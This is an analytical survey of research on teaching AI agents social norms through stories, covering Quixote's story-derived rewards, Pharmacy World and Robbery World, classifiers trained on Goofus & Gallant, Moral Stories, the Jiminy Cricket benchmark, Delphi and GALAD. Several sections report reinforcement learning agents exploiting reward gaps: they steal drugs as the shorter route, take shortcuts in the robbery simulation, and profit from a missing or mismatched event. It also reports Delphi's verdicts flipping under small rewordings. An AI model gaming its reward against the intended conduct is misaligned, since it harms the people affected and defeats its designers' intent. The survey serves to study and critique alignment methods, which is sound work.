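This objection has less force against machines, which don't fear being scolded. A reinforcement learning agent pursues whatever earns it reward, so rewarding it for acting like a story's characters gives it a reason to do so. Riedl says that Quixote, which works this way, has not learned the lesson "do not steal". As the LessWrong thread quotes him, it "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating the stories it was given. In this it differs from the shepherd, who knows the rule but has no preference for following it.

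The agent's preference may be enough for collecting a prescription, but the agent has no principle to apply in situations that the stories do not cover. Other rewards can also outweigh the preference. If the designer rewards speed as well, the agent will skip the queue whenever the time it saves earns more reward than waiting does.

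## Quixote: turning stories into rewards

Riedl and his colleague Brent Harrison built Quixote to make an agent prefer the conduct that stories describe. They set out the idea in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016). Quixote takes a set of short stories about one task, such as fetching medicine, and gives an agent points for each step along a course that the stories allow. Riedl and Harrison called the system preliminary, and it was much more modest than the hope of learning a whole culture's values from its stories.

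The closest existing method was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches somebody perform a task and works out which rewards would explain that person's actions. The person has to perform the task in the machine's surroundings. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, point out that this may be hard for elderly or disabled people, whereas a storyteller need not know anything about those surroundings. Quixote also differs in that its stories define a range of acceptable behavior. The agent looks for the course of action within that range that earns the most reward, and does not have to reproduce every story.

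### Why the agent needs a tree

Quixote first uses Scheherazade's method to turn the stories into a set of clean plots. It then combines the plots into a trajectory tree. Here are three invented plots about fetching medicine:

1. leave home, withdraw money, buy weak drugs, bring the drugs home
2. leave home, withdraw money, see the doctor, buy strong drugs, bring the drugs home
3. leave home, see the doctor, withdraw money, buy strong drugs, bring the drugs home

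The program adds one plot at a time, starting from the top of the tree. If the plot's next event is already on a branch directly below the current position, the program moves to it. Otherwise it adds a new branch. The three plots produce this tree:

```
                          leave home
                         /          \
             withdraw money        see the doctor
              /          \                |
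   buy weak drugs   see the doctor   withdraw money
         |                |               |
    bring home     buy strong drugs  buy strong drugs
                          |               |
                     bring home      bring home
```

The plots contain 14 events in total, but the tree has only 11 nodes because the plots share their beginnings. Each path from the top to the end of a branch is one complete plot.

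The agent's state includes its position in the tree, along with its location and what it is carrying. Without the tree position, the agent could collect the same reward forever. Suppose it earns 10 points for leaving home, because that appears in the stories, and loses 1 point for any action the stories do not reward. An agent with no record of its progress could keep leaving and going back inside, gaining 9 points per round trip. Stories often mention repeatable actions like these. With the tree, the agent earns the 10 points once and moves to the "leave home" node. From there, it can earn more only by withdrawing money or seeing the doctor, and it loses a point if it goes through the door again.

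The tree also gives the agent a memory. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the present state contains everything needed to choose the next action, but the right next step in a story may depend on much earlier events. For example, an agent that has just withdrawn money should buy strong drugs if it has already seen the doctor, and otherwise should see the doctor or buy weak drugs. Only one path leads to each node, so the agent's position in the tree records everything that has happened in the story so far.

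The drawback is that the agent has more to learn. Standing in the bank with money at one node of the tree is a different state from standing there with the same money at another node, so training takes longer as the tree grows. Harrison and colleagues accept this because Quixote should need training only once for each environment.

### Points for stealing and points for paying

Quixote has to match the events in the tree with things the agent can do. A person can make these matches, or a program can make them by comparing words. An action then earns points if it matches an event on a branch directly below the agent's current position. In the pharmacy experiments, the rule was

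reward = 10 × (share of stories that contain the event)

for an action that advances the plot, and −1 for anything else. The share is there because an event that many people mention is presumably more important to the task.

The errand in the tree can illustrate what this changes. Suppose that stealing takes three actions: leaving home, taking the strong drugs from the pharmacy and bringing them home. Paying takes six, because the agent must also withdraw money, see the doctor and ask the pharmacist for the drugs before buying them. Suppose too that in a larger set of stories, 80% mention the doctor, 70% mention buying strong drugs, and all mention leaving home, withdrawing money and bringing the drugs home. A designer using a plain goal reward might give 20 points for arriving home with the drugs and perhaps subtract 1 point for every action. All these figures are invented except the base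 of 10 and the −1 in the story rewards.

| Total reward | Stealing | Paying |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goal reward, no cost per action | 20 | 20 |
| Plain goal reward, each action costs 1 | 20 − 3 = 17 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| Story rewards | 10 − 1 − 1 = 8 | 10 + 10 + 8 − 1 + 7 + 10 = 44 |

Without a penalty for each action, the two routes tie under the plain reward. The penalty makes stealing better because it takes fewer actions. Discounting has the same effect, even without the penalty. If γ is 0.9, the 20 points are worth 16.2 when the agent steals and collects them on the third action, but 11.8 when it buys and collects them on the sixth.

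Under the story rewards, the thief earns points only for leaving home. The thief loses a point for taking the drugs, which is not the next event on any branch, and another for bringing them home, which is not the next event on any branch at that stage. The customer loses a point only for asking the pharmacist, which no story mentions.

The agent finds the better route through Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After every action, it corrects the estimate:

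Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action available there. α sets how far each estimate moves towards its new value. Harrison and colleagues set α to 0.5, so each estimate moves halfway, and γ to 1, so later rewards count in full.

The corrections spread backwards from the end of the errand. Once the agent has bought the drugs, bringing them home is worth 10. Buying them is worth 7 + 10 = 17, and asking the pharmacist is worth −1 + 17 = 16, although asking itself earns no points. If the agent at this stage takes the drugs off the shelf and walks home instead, it gets −2. Spreading values backwards lets the agent fill the gaps that storytellers leave. Early in training, it acts at random 80% of the time so that it tries both asking and taking. The share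 of random actions falls slowly as the estimates improve.

### Pharmacy World

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, tested the method in Pharmacy World, a grid of squares containing a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to come home with strong drugs or, failing that, weak ones. Strong drugs require money and a prescription, while weak ones require only money. The agent can get things by dealing with the people in each building or by stealing. It needs a medical examination to get a prescription, and the examination fails at random a quarter of the time.

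For this experiment, Harrison and Riedl drew a plot graph by hand and generated 213 stories from it, without using any stories from the public. The stories formed a tree of 827 nodes, which the researchers matched to actions by hand. Harrison and colleagues later described the stories as written by hand, but they gave identical figures, so they were almost certainly describing the same set.

After 200,000 attempts at the errand, the agent had learned three routes, depending on the examinations. The frequencies below assume that one failure does not make the next more likely.

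| Examinations | Frequency | Learned route |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic succeeds | 75% | clinic, bank, pharmacy (strong drugs), home |
| Clinic fails, doctor's office succeeds | 19% | clinic, bank, doctor's office, pharmacy (strong drugs), home |
| Both fail | 6% | clinic, bank, doctor's office, pharmacy (weak drugs), home |

All three routes were among the acceptable ones. This is good evidence that the rewards can steer an agent into a chosen set of plots. But Harrison and Riedl had designed the world, the plot graph and the matches themselves, and they chose the base reward of 10 because it produced acceptable behavior in practice. The agent therefore learned what the researchers thought a trip to the pharmacy should look like. The experiment did not test whether it could have learned this from other people's stories.

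Harrison and colleagues then asked people to watch replays of the Quixote agent and one of two other agents, and to say which behaved more like a human. One of the two was a baseline agent rewarded only for returning home with either kind of drug. The other copied what the majority of three human players had done in the same situation. In all, 83 people made 199 comparisons.

| Quixote compared with | Examinations | Quixote more human | Other more human | Equally human |
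|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None fail | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Baseline | First fails | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Baseline | Both fail | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| Human-based agent | None fail | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| Human-based agent | First fails | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Human-based agent | Both fail | 8 | 20 | 5 |

Viewers clearly preferred Quixote to the baseline, but they preferred the human-based agent to Quixote whenever an examination failed. The human players kept trying to get a prescription before doing anything else. Quixote's agent stopped at the bank between the clinic and the doctor's office, which was more efficient but looked less natural. The researchers suggest adding a general rule that an agent should finish one part of a task before starting another.

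When no examination failed, Quixote and the human-based agent behaved identically, yet 12 of the 33 viewers called one more human than the other. The judgments are therefore fairly noisy, but not nearly noisy enough to explain a result of 23 to 2.

The question was also about resemblance to humans, which is not the same as good conduct, since humans steal too. The researchers describe a baseline with γ at 1 and a reward only for the goal, but then stealing and paying would earn the same total reward, as in the first line of the invented example. The baseline probably also had a penalty for each action, since the researchers elsewhere explain theft by the points an agent loses at each step.

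### How one missing event brings back the thief

Some story events will match none of the agent's actions. To simulate this, Harrison and colleagues removed single events from the pharmacy tree and retrained the agent. It still behaved acceptably unless the missing event was withdrawing money, buying strong drugs or buying weak drugs. In those three cases, it went back to stealing.

The invented errand shows why. If "buy strong drugs" disappears from the tree, bringing the drugs home comes directly after the visits to the bank and the doctor. An honest agent now loses a point for asking and another for buying, and ends with 36. An agent that properly gets enough money and a prescription, but then steals the drugs from the shelf, loses only one point and ends with 37.

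Quixote therefore coped with missing events except where the agent had a dishonest alternative, which is where a norm matters. Storytellers often leave out the events at these points, just as people describing a dinner out seldom mention paying the bill. Scheherazade's method can restore an event that only some writers mention, but not one that everybody takes for granted.

A wrong match can do the same damage as a missing one. Harrison and colleagues also let a program do the matching. It used word2vec, which gives similar lists of numbers to words that appear in similar contexts, then averaged the lists for each event and each action and compared the averages. Many of its mistakes were harmless. For example, it matched "go to pharmacy" with both entering and leaving the pharmacy, but the agent can never choose between those two actions at once.

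The program also matched "buy strong drugs" with both purchasing the drugs and picking them up. Picking them up without asking is theft, but in the invented errand it would now earn the same 7 points as buying, and the thief would finish with 45 points to the customer's 44. The researchers suggest weighting each reward by how good the match is. If picking up the drugs earned 80% of the 7 points, the thief would finish with 43.6, less than the customer. At 90%, the thief would finish with 44.3, still more than the customer.

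Harrison and colleagues conclude that the designer has to set the reward values precisely wherever the agent has a tempting alternative. To do that, the designer must already know which alternatives are wrong. Riedl had turned to stories because nobody could write down all such cases in advance.

### Robbery World

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, used the same 60 bank robbery stories from the public that Scheherazade had learned from. Their simulated bank, Robbery World, has a robber called John, a teller called Sally and the police. The characters can perform 97 actions in total, including giving and taking things, pulling out a gun, shooting, opening the cash register and pressing the alarm. A single policy chooses every character's actions. The scenario ends when John leaves with the money, is arrested or dies.

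Without stories, the agent found shortcuts. When it earned reward for reaching any ending, the police turned up at once and arrested John before he had taken anything. When it earned reward for John leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and left without dealing with Sally or the police. Neither sequence follows a plot in the stories, so the researchers counted both as failures.

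After cleaning, the 60 stories produced about 350,000 plots, most of which differed only slightly in the order of events. The researchers first matched the events to actions by hand, and the agent learned to act out one of the plots. Then they had a program do the matching by calculating

sim(E, A) = (1/n) · Σ cos(e, A)

where A is the list of numbers for an action's label, each e is the list for one of the n sentences in the event E, and cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. An event and an action match if the result exceeds a threshold. The program deletes events that match no action, and plots that differed only in those events become identical.

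| Threshold | Plots left | Nodes in the tree | Resulting behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | Follows a plot on paper, but showing Sally the gun counts as many different events |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Close to the behavior with matches made by hand |
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | Follows a plot, but the police never appear |

A strict threshold leaves the police's actions unmatched because none of them resembles the wording of the stories closely enough, while a loose one produces matches that make no sense. At 0.6, for example, the program found a match for "John sees Sally", although no action in Robbery World corresponds to it. At 0.7, the program found no match for Sally taking the money out of the register or for the police arriving, but the agent still learned both steps through the same gap-filling that taught the pharmacy agent to ask for its drugs.

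Harrison and Riedl present the shrinking tree as some evidence that the method will remain practical when a set of stories allows a huge number of plots. But the tree shrinks because the program discards events, and at a threshold of 0.8 it has discarded the police. The agent's behavior counts as "consistent" at all three thresholds, but this means only that the events it completed form one of the remaining plots. That is a weak test when the same gesture with a gun represents half the story's events.

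Robbery World is the clearest example of Quixote teaching an agent whatever its stories describe. The agent there learned to rob a bank from stories about bank robberies, just as the Pharmacy World agent learned to pay from stories about paying. The method is the same in both, except that in Robbery World the researchers used a base reward of 2 and weighted it by the quality of the match instead of by how many stories mention the event. Harrison and Riedl chose a crime because they wanted believable characters for video games, which need villains.

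The stories contain signs of disapproval, but the rewards do not preserve them. One of the 60 stories ends with John's arrest and conviction for robbery, which a reader takes as punishment. If the arrest is the next event in the plot, it earns points just as demanding the money did. Robbery World has no action for a conviction, so that event would disappear during matching. Because the system counts every event in its stories as a step forward, it cannot make the earlier distinction between describing conduct and approving of it.

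In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), Riedl explains why he expected simple stories to do better. He says people who write them tend to describe what should happen, so the characters stand in line, are polite and don't steal. That is plausible for a story about withdrawing money from a bank. When the presenter asked whether he was putting his own moral values into the robot, Riedl replied that the values came from "whomever we choose to tell the stories". The person who picks the topic has at least as much influence, since the writers who told a robber's story had been asked to write one.

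### A single story and a list of facts

Riedl's group later tried to do without the tree and the dozens of stories. *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) guides an agent through text games with a single story. In the game *9:05*, the player wakes up and has to go to work. An ordinary agent goes straight to work, because only that earns points. The researchers' story describes a person who first eats a Pop-Tart for breakfast and showers.

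The program turns the story into a set of facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (You, DRINK, coffee). While the agent plays, it builds a similar set of facts about the game. Whenever a new fact in the game is also in the story, the agent gets extra points. Its reward at each step is

r′ = r + a·rₛ + b·rₑ

where r is the game's own score, rₛ is the reward for new facts that match the story, rₑ is a reward for discovering anything new, and a and b set how much the extras count. Since only new facts earn points, drinking the same coffee twice does not pay, and the agent needs no tree to prevent it.

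A person or a language model can write the story, which may mention things the game does not contain. A story from ChatGPT included a cup of coffee, which *9:05* does not have. The agent gets no points for the coffee and carries on. A different story can also give the agent a different character, such as a refined man who showers, uses the toilet and dresses before breakfast.

Peng and colleagues deliberately leave out the order of events and expect the agent to learn by trial and error which things must come first. That works for physical requirements, since nobody can drink coffee before it is made, but less well for norms. Nothing physically stops a customer from walking to the front of the queue, so the agent would learn to wait its turn only if the game had a rule about it. The game's own score can also outweigh the extra points from the story.

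### What the claims of 2016 amount to

The researchers made strong claims for Quixote. They defined value alignment as a property of an agent that can only pursue goals that benefit humans, and said that their story rewards prevent "psychotic-appearing behavior". In the Georgia Tech press release *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Riedl says that understanding stories can "eliminate" such behavior in robots. In the pharmacy experiments, the phrase refers to stealing the drugs instead of buying them, which is an odd description because the agent is taking the shortest route to the only thing its designer rewarded.

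The press release describes a robot that could rob the pharmacy, deal politely with the pharmacists or wait in line, and says Quixote would reward it for waiting patiently and paying. The pharmacy experiments included paying, but the plot graph contains no queue and no polite or rude way of asking, so the agent could not learn patience or manners. The press release also says Quixote rewards an agent for acting like a story's protagonist and not like the antagonist, but in Robbery World the protagonist is the robber.

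Quixote does not penalise harm as such. In Pharmacy World, the agent loses 1 point for stealing, the same as for any other action that fails to advance the plot, such as walking one square across the grid. It avoids theft only because the honest route collects more points. If that route were blocked, theft would be no worse than anything else that ended the errand. Harrison and Riedl seem to have recognised this, explaining that they put weak drugs in the pharmacy because an agent that failed to get a prescription would otherwise have had to steal to finish. Real pharmacies do not guarantee an honest way of finishing every errand. Harrison and Riedl also count it as an advantage that the agent can depart from the stories in extreme situations, but the rewards give it no way to tell which departures would be wrong.

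Quixote's developers conceded from the start that "it may not be possible to prevent all harm to human beings", as the World Economic Forum's *Worried about killer robots?* (2016) reports. They also predicted that an AI that has adopted a society's values will try to avoid behavior that appears psychotic, except in the most extreme circumstances. In the press release, Riedl calls Quixote a primitive first step towards moral reasoning, best suited to robots with a limited purpose. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots?*, the system works best on tasks very similar to those in its stories.

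The prediction about harm went furthest beyond the evidence. In his position paper, Riedl wrote that agents acting on social values "will naturally avoid", whenever possible, situations that harm or inconvenience people. Pharmacy World could not test this, because theft was the only misconduct available and the designers knew about it in advance. Characters could hurt one another in Robbery World, but there the stories led the agent to act out the robbery. When the agent was rewarded simply for reaching any ending, John was arrested before he took any money.

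By August 2017, Riedl had narrowed the aim. According to the National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Challenges in Machine Generation of Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data* (2017), he distinguished a strong form of value alignment, in which a robot never harms anyone even by accident, from a weak form, in which it shares people's values and acts on them. He thought the strong form nearly impossible and the weak form more reasonable. He also said that different cultures would need different agents, which raised the question of who would decide what an AI reads. When an audience member asked whether the robot or its owner should be held responsible if the robot took medicine without paying, Riedl said such questions were why the legal system had to be involved.

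## Judging right conduct with models trained on stories

Quixote rewarded an agent only for following the plots in its stories about one task, so an agent trained on pharmacy stories learned nothing about how to behave in a post office. Riedl, Harrison and their colleagues then tried a more general approach, training a classifier (a program that sorts its inputs into categories) to read a sentence about what somebody did and label the conduct "normative" (in line with social norms) or "non-normative". An agent could consult such a classifier in any situation that somebody can describe in words.

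### Goofus and Gallant

To train the classifier, the researchers needed stories with good and bad conduct already marked. They used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip about two boys in everyday situations that the American children's magazine *Highlights* has published since the 1940s. Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so the boy's name serves as the label. A program trained on the strip does not have to work out whether the author approves of a character, something Quixote could not do with its bank robber.

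In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues used the text of strips from 1995 to 2017, 1,387 sentences in all, and left out older strips because manners have changed. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns, trained several programs on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half.

| Who or what labelled the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the comic | 90.8% |
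| XLNet, trained on the comic | 84.6% |
| A network designed to detect positive and negative tone, trained on the comic | 75.4% |
| BERT, not trained on the comic | 61.4% |
| 20 people | 81.8% |

BERT and XLNet are language models from 2018 and 2019 that had already learned general English from large amounts of text. BERT did better than the people, but it had first been trained on hundreds of examples of the comic's standards. The instructions may also have misled people, who had to judge whether the behavior would be surprising in its context. Bad behavior can be unsurprising, as when a boy interrupts his mother.

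In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on a slightly larger share of the same sentences, and its accuracy rose to 94.05%. A ready-made program for detecting positive and negative tone scored only 62.46%, so the labels do not simply follow tone. One sentence that was difficult for the classifiers was a boy's "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry". Breaking the camera is bad and owning up to it is good, but the classifier can assign only one label.

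The 2025 team also added pictures from 819 of the panels. On this smaller set, a model given only the text scored 72.9%, one given only the pictures 72.3%, and one given both 76.8%. The text model's drop from 94% is surprisingly large, since its training set was only about a fifth smaller. Accuracy may depend a good deal on which strips end up in the training and test sets.

### The same classifier on other stories

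To see whether their classifiers worked beyond the comic, Frazier and colleagues tested them on two other kinds of story. The first came from *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, after they had removed racist and misogynistic entries. In one entry, a man learns that his friend is accused of a crime and tries to prove the friend's innocence. In another, a man heavily in debt forges a friend's signature. The second came from plot summaries on fan websites for science fiction such as *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*.

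Five American workers labelled each sentence, and the researchers kept only those on which all or nearly all of them agreed. This left 555 of 900 *Plotto* sentences and 445 of 800 science fiction sentences, so the test contains mostly clear cases.

The paper's precision and recall figures imply that one label was more common than the other, especially in *Plotto*. The first row of the table shows the score a program would get by always choosing the more common label.

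| Accuracy | *Plotto* | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the more common label (calculated) | about 74% | about 63% |
| BERT, trained only on the comic | 74.1% | 65.0% |
| XLNet, trained only on the comic | 54.3% | 73.1% |
| BERT, with further training on the new stories | 83.8% | 87.4% |

On *Plotto*, BERT was no more accurate than a rule that always gives the more common label. It had still learned something, because it found about half of the less common cases and the rule would find none. XLNet did clearly better than the rule on science fiction but much worse on *Plotto*. Frazier and colleagues conclude that stories can provide a "strong and robust" starting point for judging conduct. Their results support this only for a classifier that has also trained on labelled examples of the new kind of story.

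The workers, like the 20 people who judged the comic, were told to consider whether the behavior would be surprising. Frazier and colleagues therefore measured something between a norm and a mere regularity, the distinction that the tooth-brushing example illustrates. For science fiction, the workers also had to judge behavior by the standards of the fictional world. The researchers also acknowledge that the labels reflect American values and that the classifier processes one sentence at a time, although whether an action is acceptable often depends on what happened earlier.

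### Combining the classifier with a task

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used the classifier to guide agents in text games. They describe it as 83% and 85% accurate on new kinds of story without further training, but in the 2019 results it reached that accuracy only with further training.

A normative prior is a model trained to judge whether conduct is socially acceptable, which steers an agent while it learns some other task. For each action, the classifier produces two raw scores, L₊ for acceptable and L₋ for unacceptable. The researchers tried three ways of using them. Two change the reward:

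R′ = R × L₊

R′ = R × (L₊ − L₋)

where R is the game's own reward for the action. The other method, *policy shaping*, leaves the reward alone and changes the agent's choice:

L′ₐ = Lₐ × (L₊ − L₋)

Here Lₐ is the agent's own score for action a, and the agent is more likely to choose actions with higher scores. Suppose that an agent playing a superhero gives 2 to shooting a robber and 1 to persuading him to surrender. These scores make it choose shooting 73% of the time. If the classifier's difference L₊ − L₋ is −0.5 for shooting and 1.5 for persuading, the scores become −1 and 1.5, and the agent now shoots only 8% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

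Taken literally, the shaping formula could make an action more likely even though the agent avoids it and the classifier labels it as wrong. The agent's score for an action can be negative, and multiplying it by the classifier's negative score gives a positive number.

The reward formulas have a different weakness. They multiply the game's reward, so an action that earns nothing in the game gets no reward from the formulas either, however kind it is. This matters when good conduct is separate from the task, as in the last of the three games.

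- In Playground World, a member of a sports team has to collect and put on sports gear, attend a meeting and go out to play. The agent may also help teammates or interrupt them, but needs to do neither.
- In Superhero World, the agent has to get information about a bank robbery and then stop it. It can do the informant a favor or beat him, and can talk the robbers into surrendering or shoot them. The violent route is shorter.
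- In Clerk World, a post office worker earns points for stamping forms. Each time the worker helps or talks to somebody, one randomly chosen form stops earning points.

In the first two games, every agent learned to earn the maximum score, including one trained without the classifier. In Superhero World, that agent mostly took the violent route. Agents with either of the changed rewards almost always took the peaceful one, and the agent with policy shaping usually did.

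In Clerk World, the agents with changed rewards hardly ever helped anyone, as the formulas imply. The policy-shaping agent helped much more but earned only about 40% of the highest score. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the post office's goals, and the researchers point out that a designer can adjust the balance by scaling the classifier's scores.

With two of the three methods, about 40% of the agents' counted actions in Playground World were "normative". Taken literally, the paper's definition of a normative action includes any action that is neither part of the shortest route nor a cause of failure. That would include interrupting a teammate, so the figure may overstate how well the agents behaved.

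### What the classifier made of ordinary actions

The classifier judged written descriptions, so the researchers paid workers to describe each action in several ways. This kept the researchers' own wording from deciding the result, but wording still mattered. In Superhero World, they trained agents on three sets of descriptions. With two sets, the agent strongly preferred the peaceful actions. With the third, the classifier mislabeled some actions and the agent mixed peaceful and violent conduct.

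The paper also lists the classifier's average scores for the actions, rescaled so that they are easier to compare.

| Action | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

On average, the classifier rated making fun of others as more acceptable than walking south. It learned from a comic in which every action is either good or bad, so it had no category for neutral actions. It may also have learned little about violence, which is rare in a strip about sharing and doing homework. The agents' peaceful behavior in Superhero World therefore depended on small differences between scores, some in the wrong direction.

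*Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020) used the same classifier to train a language model to write less about bad conduct. This training passes on the classifier's mistakes in the same way.

### A right and a wrong way to the same goal

The comic does not state which norm Goofus breaks or what he was trying to do. Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Stories*, collected 12,000 short stories that do. Each has seven sentences, written to a fixed plan. In one of them:

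1. **Norm:** people should keep their pets on a leash.
2. **Situation:** James takes his border collie on long walks because she has a lot of energy.
3. **Intention:** he wants to tire her out so that she is calm at home.
4. **Right action:** he keeps her on the leash and walks her for an hour.
5. **Consequence:** at home, she flops on the floor, exhausted.
6. **Wrong action:** he lets her off the leash to run around.
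7. **Consequence:** she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control.

Both actions tire the dog out, so only the norm distinguishes the right one from the wrong one. Quixote's pharmacy presented the same kind of choice, between buying the drugs and stealing them. The researchers let paid writers choose norms from an existing collection and told them to avoid words such as "steal" in the actions, so that a program could not identify the wrong action by its vocabulary.

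They then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to judge whether an action was right. Its accuracy depended on how much of the story it was given. The accuracy ranges cover three test sets, one designed to contain unfamiliar norms, another few words that give away the answer, and the third pairs of similarly worded actions.

| What the model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The action alone | 79–84% |
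| The action and the norm | 87–92% |
| The action, norm, situation and intention | 90–93% |
| All of these and the consequence | 99% |

The near-perfect score in the last row is less impressive than it looks because writers almost always gave right actions happy results and wrong ones unhappy results, so the model could classify actions by the mood of the ending. A model that relied on this would label Jack's thefts from the giant as right because his story ends happily.

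Writing examples of good conduct turned out to be harder than recognising them. The researchers gave a language model a norm, a situation and an intention, and asked for an action that either followed or broke the norm. Human judges found that only 66% of the actions matched the instruction. For James, the model wrote that he makes sure to take his dog on long walks, which serves his goal but leaves out the leash.

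A longer procedure raised the figure to 89%. The program writes ten possible actions, and a classifier picks the best. The program then writes ten consequences of that action and keeps the most plausible. Finally, it writes ten new actions, taking that consequence into account, and keeps the best. With this method, the program has James buy a leash and use it. The improvement came from checking drafts and predicting results, and the models were the same size as before.

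The models were worse at stating the norm. Given both actions and their consequences, a model wrote a norm that explained the difference in 74% of cases, and its norms were less varied than those people wrote. Stating the norm is closer to what Riedl hoped machines would do, since most stories leave it out. The 130 writers were also a narrow group. Of these, 98.5% lived in the United States and about 77% identified as white, so the norms mostly reflect that group's views.

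### Text adventures with the crimes marked

All three games in the normative prior experiments were small and built for them. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 full-length text adventures, nearly all published by Infocom in the 1980s. The title refers to the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience.

Graduate and undergraduate students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking every passage where a player could do something morally significant. Each label records whether the action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder gets a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1. The students judged each action by itself, so breaking into a house counts as bad even if the player has a good reason.

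The labels showed that the games sometimes reward immoral actions. In one scene the player earns points for killing a lizard gruesomely, while in another the player helps an old man and earns nothing. In expert solutions to the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. An agent trained on the score would learn these actions too.

To counter this, the researchers gave an agent what they call an artificial conscience. They trained RoBERTa on short descriptions of everyday conduct that people had labelled right or wrong, and used it to adjust the agent's estimate of each action's value:

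Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 if f(a) > τ, and Q(s, a) otherwise

where f(a) is the model's score for how immoral action a is and τ is a threshold. A penalty of 10 is so large that it in effect bans the action. The model sees only a sentence made from the command, such as "I open the door.", and does not know whose door it is.

The conscience reduced the average harm to others from 3.13 to 1.90, or by 39%. (The paper's text gives 64% in one place, which does not match its table.) It barely lowered the agents' scores: they completed 3.64% of each game with the conscience and 3.68% without it. The expert solutions, which finish the games, accumulated 14.12 points of harm, some of it presumably unavoidable. An agent that got further into the games might therefore face choices between progress and good conduct that these agents never met.

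Replacing the model with the true labels cut the harm to 0.13, so most of the harm that remained when the model was used came from its errors. The model answered only 63.4% of questions correctly on a hard test of everyday morality.

### Delphi, trained on judgments

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, introduced Delphi, a model with 11 billion parameters that learned from people's judgments instead of from the conduct of characters. Its 1.7 million training examples pair descriptions of situations with judgments, such as "killing a bear" with "wrong". Unlike the Goofus and Gallant classifier, Delphi can also classify an action as neutral.

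Delphi's training data does include some stories. One of its five collections is Moral Stories, and another contains anecdotes from a Reddit forum whose users judge one another's behavior. In both, people have already judged the behavior described. This avoids the problem of learning from villains and from thieves who live happily ever after, but it also means giving up Riedl's hope that machines could learn from stories nobody has judged.

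When the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in 2021, people soon found that they could change its verdicts by adding a few words. Its verdict on genocide, for example, was favorable if the question added that this would make everybody happy. The Goofus and Gallant classifier was similarly sensitive to wording, so training Delphi on 1.7 million judgments had not solved the problem.

In their 2025 paper on the comic, Al Nahian and colleagues also object that Delphi cannot provide the principle behind a verdict and that data from online forums may be biased or unsuitable. They prefer the comic, which was written to teach children, although it is a much smaller source and reflects the standards of one magazine.

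Jiang and two other members of the Delphi team later worked on a project that used Delphi to guide agents. In the project's paper, *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) write that Delphi's training data lean heavily towards Western norms and that the model may have learned socially unacceptable views. They warn against treating its values as universal or using their agents to judge people's real conduct.

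### GALAD: changing which actions come to mind

The researchers' agent, GALAD, played the Jiminy Cricket games. A game such as *Zork I* allows around 10¹⁴ commands per step, and Delphi is too large to run at every step, so they ran it in advance.

1. They collected records of people and expert programs playing other text games. Each record gives a situation and the action taken.
2. Delphi estimated the probability that each action was bad in its situation.
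3. They trained a language model about a hundredth of Delphi's size to suggest actions, giving each example a weight of 1 − P(bad). An action that Delphi considered 90% likely to be bad counted for only a tenth as much as a harmless one.
4. In the games, the small model suggested a few commands, and a reinforcement learning agent learned which of them earned the most points.

The agent's reward therefore contains no penalty for bad conduct. Instead, the small model rarely suggests it. The "harm" measure in the table does not account for how serious each action was, so the figures differ from those of Hendrycks and colleagues.

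| Agent | Harm | Share of game completed | Harm per point of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moral guidance | 2.35 | 3.48% | 0.68 |
| Conscience from 2021 | 1.48 | 3.39% | 0.44 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% | 0.33 |
| GALAD, also guided by the true labels | 0.45 | 3.52% | 0.13 |

The paper's main claim is that GALAD reduced harmful behavior by 25% compared with the earlier conscience. That figure is for harm per point of completion; harm itself fell by 15%. When the researchers reversed Delphi's judgments, so that the small model favored bad actions, the agent did more harm (2.2) and completed less of the games (3.49%). Bad conduct was therefore not the more efficient choice, at least in the early stretches of these games.

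Ammanabrolu and colleagues also checked the labels by showing five workers each of 210 scenes, along with the preceding turns of the game. The workers considered 81% of the scenes morally significant. They agreed with the students on whether the action was good or bad 67% of the time, but matched the full label, including its target and seriousness, only 24% of the time. The tests therefore detect large falls in harm more reliably than small ones, and the difference between 1.48 and 1.26 is not large.

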